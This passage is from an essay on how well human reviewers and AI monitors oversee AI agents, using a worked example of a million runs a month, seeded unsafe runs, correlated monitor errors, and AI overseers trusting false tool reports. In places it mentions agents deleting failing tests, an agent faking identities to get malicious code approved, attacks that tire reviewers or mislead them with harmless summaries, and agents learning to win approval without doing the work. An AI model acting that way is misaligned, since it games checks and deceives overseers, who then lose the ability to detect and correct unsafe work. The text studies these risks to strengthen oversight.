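Flagged runs are different because most flags are likely to be false alarms, so the reviewer may learn to distrust the monitor and trust the agents. Her position is much like that of a doctor who sees mostly needless drug warnings.

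The problem of volume clearly carries over to AI overseeing AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster than people can review their work, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

Time pressure varies more between overseers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people using an agent have to pursue their own goal while supervising it. Dedicated reviewers only have to supervise, so a monitoring team may check more than Claude Code's users do. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents reduces the attention and skill that overseers need. They rely largely on research into other uses of automation and AI, so their argument mostly applies the first premise and adds little separate evidence for it.

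### One million runs a month

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a month, of which 100 are unsafe. A monitor flags 5,000 runs, including 90 of the unsafe ones. People review every flagged run and a random 1,000 of the other 995,000. At ten minutes per run, the reviews would occupy about six people full time.

If reviewers recognise 90% of the unsafe runs they see, they catch 81 a month among the flagged runs. If their sensitivity falls to 50%, they catch 45, and 36 more unsafe runs a month get through. The spot check hardly changes, because only ten of the unflagged runs are unsafe and a sample of 1,000 finds about 0.01 of them a month at either sensitivity. Complacency therefore does the most harm in the review of flagged runs, where the agents have behaved safely in 98% of cases and reviewers may come to expect safe behaviour.

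*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people more flags can make oversight worse. Suppose the company makes its monitor more sensitive, and it flags 10,000 runs, 95 of them unsafe. If the longer queue reduces the reviewers' sensitivity from 90% to 80%, they will catch 76 unsafe runs instead of 81.

Now suppose the reviewers stay at 90%, but the monitor starts detecting only 40 of the 100 unsafe runs. Each month, the spot check would have about a 5% chance of including a missed run that the reviewer recognises. The company would have to wait more than four years for a 95% chance of finding one.

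The company would notice sooner that reviewers were catching 36 unsafe runs a month among the flags instead of 81. The drop might mean that the agents had become safer or that the reviewers had become less careful. To find out which, the company could seed 200 unsafe runs a month.

| | At first | Reviewers get worse | Monitor gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real unsafe runs flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
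| Real unsafe runs caught among the flags | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Average number found by the spot check | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Seeded runs flagged, out of 200 | 180 | 180 | 80 |
| Seeded runs caught among the flags | 162 | 90 | 72 |

The drop from about 180 flagged seeds to 80 is far too large to be due to chance, and the company would see it in the first month. If the monitor still flagged 180 but reviewers caught only 90 of them, the problem would lie with the reviewers.

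Seeds can reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include. Suppose the monitor used to detect 90 real unsafe runs, and in 50 of them an agent deleted tests that its code had failed. None of the seeds contains this behaviour. If the monitor stops recognising it, the monitor will detect only 40 real unsafe runs but still flag about 180 seeds, so the company might well conclude that its agents had become safer.

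Tuning a monitor to the seeds could also make it worse at detecting everything else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that AI models given a narrow task leave out hazards they would otherwise mention.

### What is easier with agents

A SOC that wants a realistic seeded attack may have to stage one, but an AI developer can generate records of unsafe runs to use as seeds. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a process in which one model writes a transcript of a misbehaving agent, another judges whether it looks realistic, and the transcript is revised until it passes. The resulting transcripts include examples of agents sabotaging research or gaining access to data without permission. However, if the model that writes the transcripts is similar to the one that monitors the agents, the transcripts may mostly contain failures that the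 monitor recognises easily.

The company can also test its reviewers continuously. In the example, the 180 flagged seeds would give each of the six reviewers 30 tests a month, so each would complete 100 in under four months. The seeds would also raise the share of unsafe runs among the flags from 1.8% to 5.2%, which might make reviewers a little less likely to miss one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a seed could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

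Another advantage is that a company can replay recorded runs. Before it replaces a monitor, it can give the old and new versions the same month of runs and have people review those that only the old one flags. If the old version flags 90 unsafe runs and the new one flags 40, at least 50 unsafe runs will be in that group, including any with failures nobody seeded. At least one in 100 runs in the group would be unsafe, compared with one in 99,500 of the runs the spot check normally draws from. Replay is less useful when the agents have changed and the monitor hasn't, because both versions may miss the same new failure.

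### When the monitor shares the agent's mistakes

An agent may run a destructive command because its training data described the command wrongly, and a monitor trained on much the same data could misjudge the command too. A second AI is a weaker check than it seems if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

AI graders seem to favour models like themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct against 41%. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable.

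Adding a second monitor helps less if its errors overlap with the first one's. If the monitors miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of unsafe runs, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of unsafe runs. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one unsafe run in 100. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the monitors' misses were as strongly correlated, both would miss 4.2 unsafe runs in 100 for monitors from the same family and 3.3 for monitors from different families. The second monitor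 would still catch about six of the ten unsafe runs that the first missed, or about seven if it came from another family. It would therefore be worth having, but choosing it from another family would make little difference.

Large panels of AI judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences were related. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and some questions were ambiguous, so the error rate may be lower in clearer cases. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also found that ten judges were worth only about 3.5 independent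 ones. The dependence was stronger among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors do. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three AI forecasters had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

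However, a human spot check helps only if people can recognise what the AI missed, and differences among people don't guarantee that they can. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that mammogram lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. Anthropic's paid testers likewise blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands that its classifier missed than of those it caught.

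### AI overseers can over-rely on tools too

A monitor may also receive reports from other software, such as a security scan or a summary by another AI. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether language models check such reports. The researchers asked models whether pieces of code had a security flaw, and attached notes from a tool that looks for missing safety checks. Some notes wrongly marked a missing check as present, and others wrongly marked a check as missing from code that had already been fixed. Liu and Gao compared the effects of these false notes with those of true notes about the same operations in the code.

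False assurances did more harm than false alarms. They significantly reduced detection of flawed code in five of the 11 model configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of them. False assurances reduced one DeepSeek model's detection from 75% to 64%. That model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

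The models seem to have treated verification as unnecessary, as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce an event. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked the DeepSeek model to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually find the error. Establishing that a check is missing may still be somewhat harder than finding one that exists.

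Asking the model to treat assurances as unverified claims raised its detection from 64% to 82% in the first set of code. In new code, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Verifying each claim in a separate request worked better, raising detection from 54% to 66% in another set. With a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and tested isolated pieces of C and C++ code, so the effect on a working monitor could be larger or smaller.

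Over-reliance also occurs outside security. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted false claims in summaries written by another AI, and 14 models repeated them in 40% of cases on average. In a harder task with long documents, the models adopted the false claim 92% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without it. Sometimes a model had the right answer in its written reasoning but gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

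More capable models may not solve this. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents adopted a specialised classifier's output almost wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely. Several AI checks can therefore amount to one. For example, a scanner might wrongly report that some code is safe. If a second AI accepts that report and a monitor accepts the second AI's summary, the human reviewer will see three approvals that all depend on the scanner.

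But AI overseers aren't always too trusting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements in which the evidence of any error was visible. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some AI overseers to reject correct work, but did not make AI overseers miss errors. In practice, this would send more false alarms to people.

### Can the reviewer judge the work?

Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to tell whether an agent did its job properly. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

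Skill made a difference, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Attention may have mattered too. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure doesn't keep people alert for long. The study had no group that reviewed the code without having used the agent, so it can't show how many of the misses were due to over-reliance.

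People can also disagree about what counts as unsafe. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed in 128 of 160 runs on whether the agent had behaved safely. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), annotators had a specific safety criterion for each case and agreed on 210 of 216. The two studies used different runs, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap. But a company that measures its reviewers' sensitivity needs a clear definition of an unsafe run, or it will count some reasonable disagreements as misses.

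Better displays don't necessarily make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Failures that avoid attention

An agent's failures may depend on what people are likely to notice, whereas a tumour looks the same however tired the radiologist is. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* describes a UK government test in which an agent created fake online identities to try to persuade a person to approve malicious code, but failed. Attackers may also exploit the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire people with approval requests or mislead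 them with harmless-looking summaries.

Training could have a similar effect without any attacker. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Agents could then get better at winning approval without getting better at the work. They don't show that this feedback loop has occurred in a real system.

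If failures adapt in this way, reviewers will miss a larger share of real failures than their results on seeded runs suggest. With a random sample, at least, an agent can't know in advance which runs people will read.

### Are human spot checks worth keeping?

The best argument for keeping people who read random runs is that every automated check has gaps. Seeded failures cover only problems somebody has imagined, a second monitor may make the same errors as the first, and replaying runs through two monitors reveals only what at least one of them flags. A person reading a random run might notice something nobody was looking for. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of research papers. It found that AI reviewers repeated one another's comments far more than human reviewers did. It concludes that AI should complement human reviewers, although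 one AI system scored above the best human reviewer of each paper.

People can also benefit from AI help without deferring to it. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity*, showing people only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-aligned models will still need human oversight. Developers often train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even when those answers discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want companies to audit approvals against independent measures of how well people are checking.

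Critics reply that human reviewers often don't really check. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, as saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Patrick Hall of George Washington University similarly says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that if a reviewer finds nothing wrong day after day, "your brain will tune out".

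Brandwine would instead hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does. This gives the deployer a reason to be careful, but it isn't a way to find unsafe runs. Brandwine mainly discusses people who approve one action after another, which is a different job from reading a random sample. Amazon, which sells tools for building agents, also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less.

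A more serious objection to spot checks is that a clean result can leave thousands of unsafe runs undetected. The company in the example could truthfully announce that its staff had read 1,000 random runs and found nothing wrong. If its reviewers recognise 90% of unsafe runs, there could still be about 3,300 unsafe runs among those the monitor passed that month. If they recognise half, there could be about 6,000. Such an announcement could easily create the false sense of security that Green warned about.

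The company would also be unlikely to discover much. If the monitor works well and reviewers are at 90%, a year of spot checks has about a 10% chance of finding even one unsafe run. If the monitor detects only 40 in 100, the chance is about 48%. If the company did find one, it could search its old records for similar failures and add examples to its seeds.

It therefore seems reasonable to keep a small random sample, but not to count it as protection against individual unsafe runs. AI developers could also provide evidence that their human oversight works, as Green proposed for government agencies. A developer that cites spot checks as a safeguard would publish how many runs people read, what share of deliberately planted unsafe runs they recognised, and how many unsafe runs the monitor could still have missed.
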